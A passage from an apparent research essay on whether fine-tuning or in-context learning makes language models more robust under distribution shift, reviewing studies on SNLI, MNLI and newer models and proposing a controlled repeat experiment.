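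Fine-tuning was therefore the more data-efficient method here, but this did not make it more robust. However, the OOD part of this test is odd. If the original language allows "1 2 3" and an altered one has "1 3 2" in its place, a string from the altered language is a mistake in the original. There is little reason to expect a model that had learned the original rules perfectly to prefer such strings. When Ghosh and colleagues repeated the comparison on MNLI and held out some genres of text, fine-tuning did better on both familiar and unfamiliar genres.

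### The missing experiment

Liu and colleagues concluded that a method can make a model more data-efficient without making it more robust, and that still holds. Newer results are mixed on whether extra task data helps under a distribution shift. It helped OLMo-7B and the larger OPT models but hurt GPT-4o-mini and Gemini on hard NLI tests. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) reports that methods designed to make training more efficient, including selective sampling of the data, left vision and language models more vulnerable to adversarial and privacy attacks.

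None of these newer studies repeats the direct test on current models. Liu and colleagues left in-context learning for future work, and the later comparisons mostly fix the number of examples instead of matching ID accuracy. A proper repeat would use current models that differ in only one respect, such as size or amount of pretraining data. Researchers would give each model between zero and several thousand examples, both in the prompt and through fine-tuning, and compare OOD scores at equal ID accuracy on several kinds of shift.

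SNLI would be a poor task for this experiment. GPT-4o-mini scored 85% before fine-tuning and 92.5% after 10,000 examples, which leaves only 7.5 points for comparing learning curves. The experiment needs a task that current models can't already do, with test items that have never been public.
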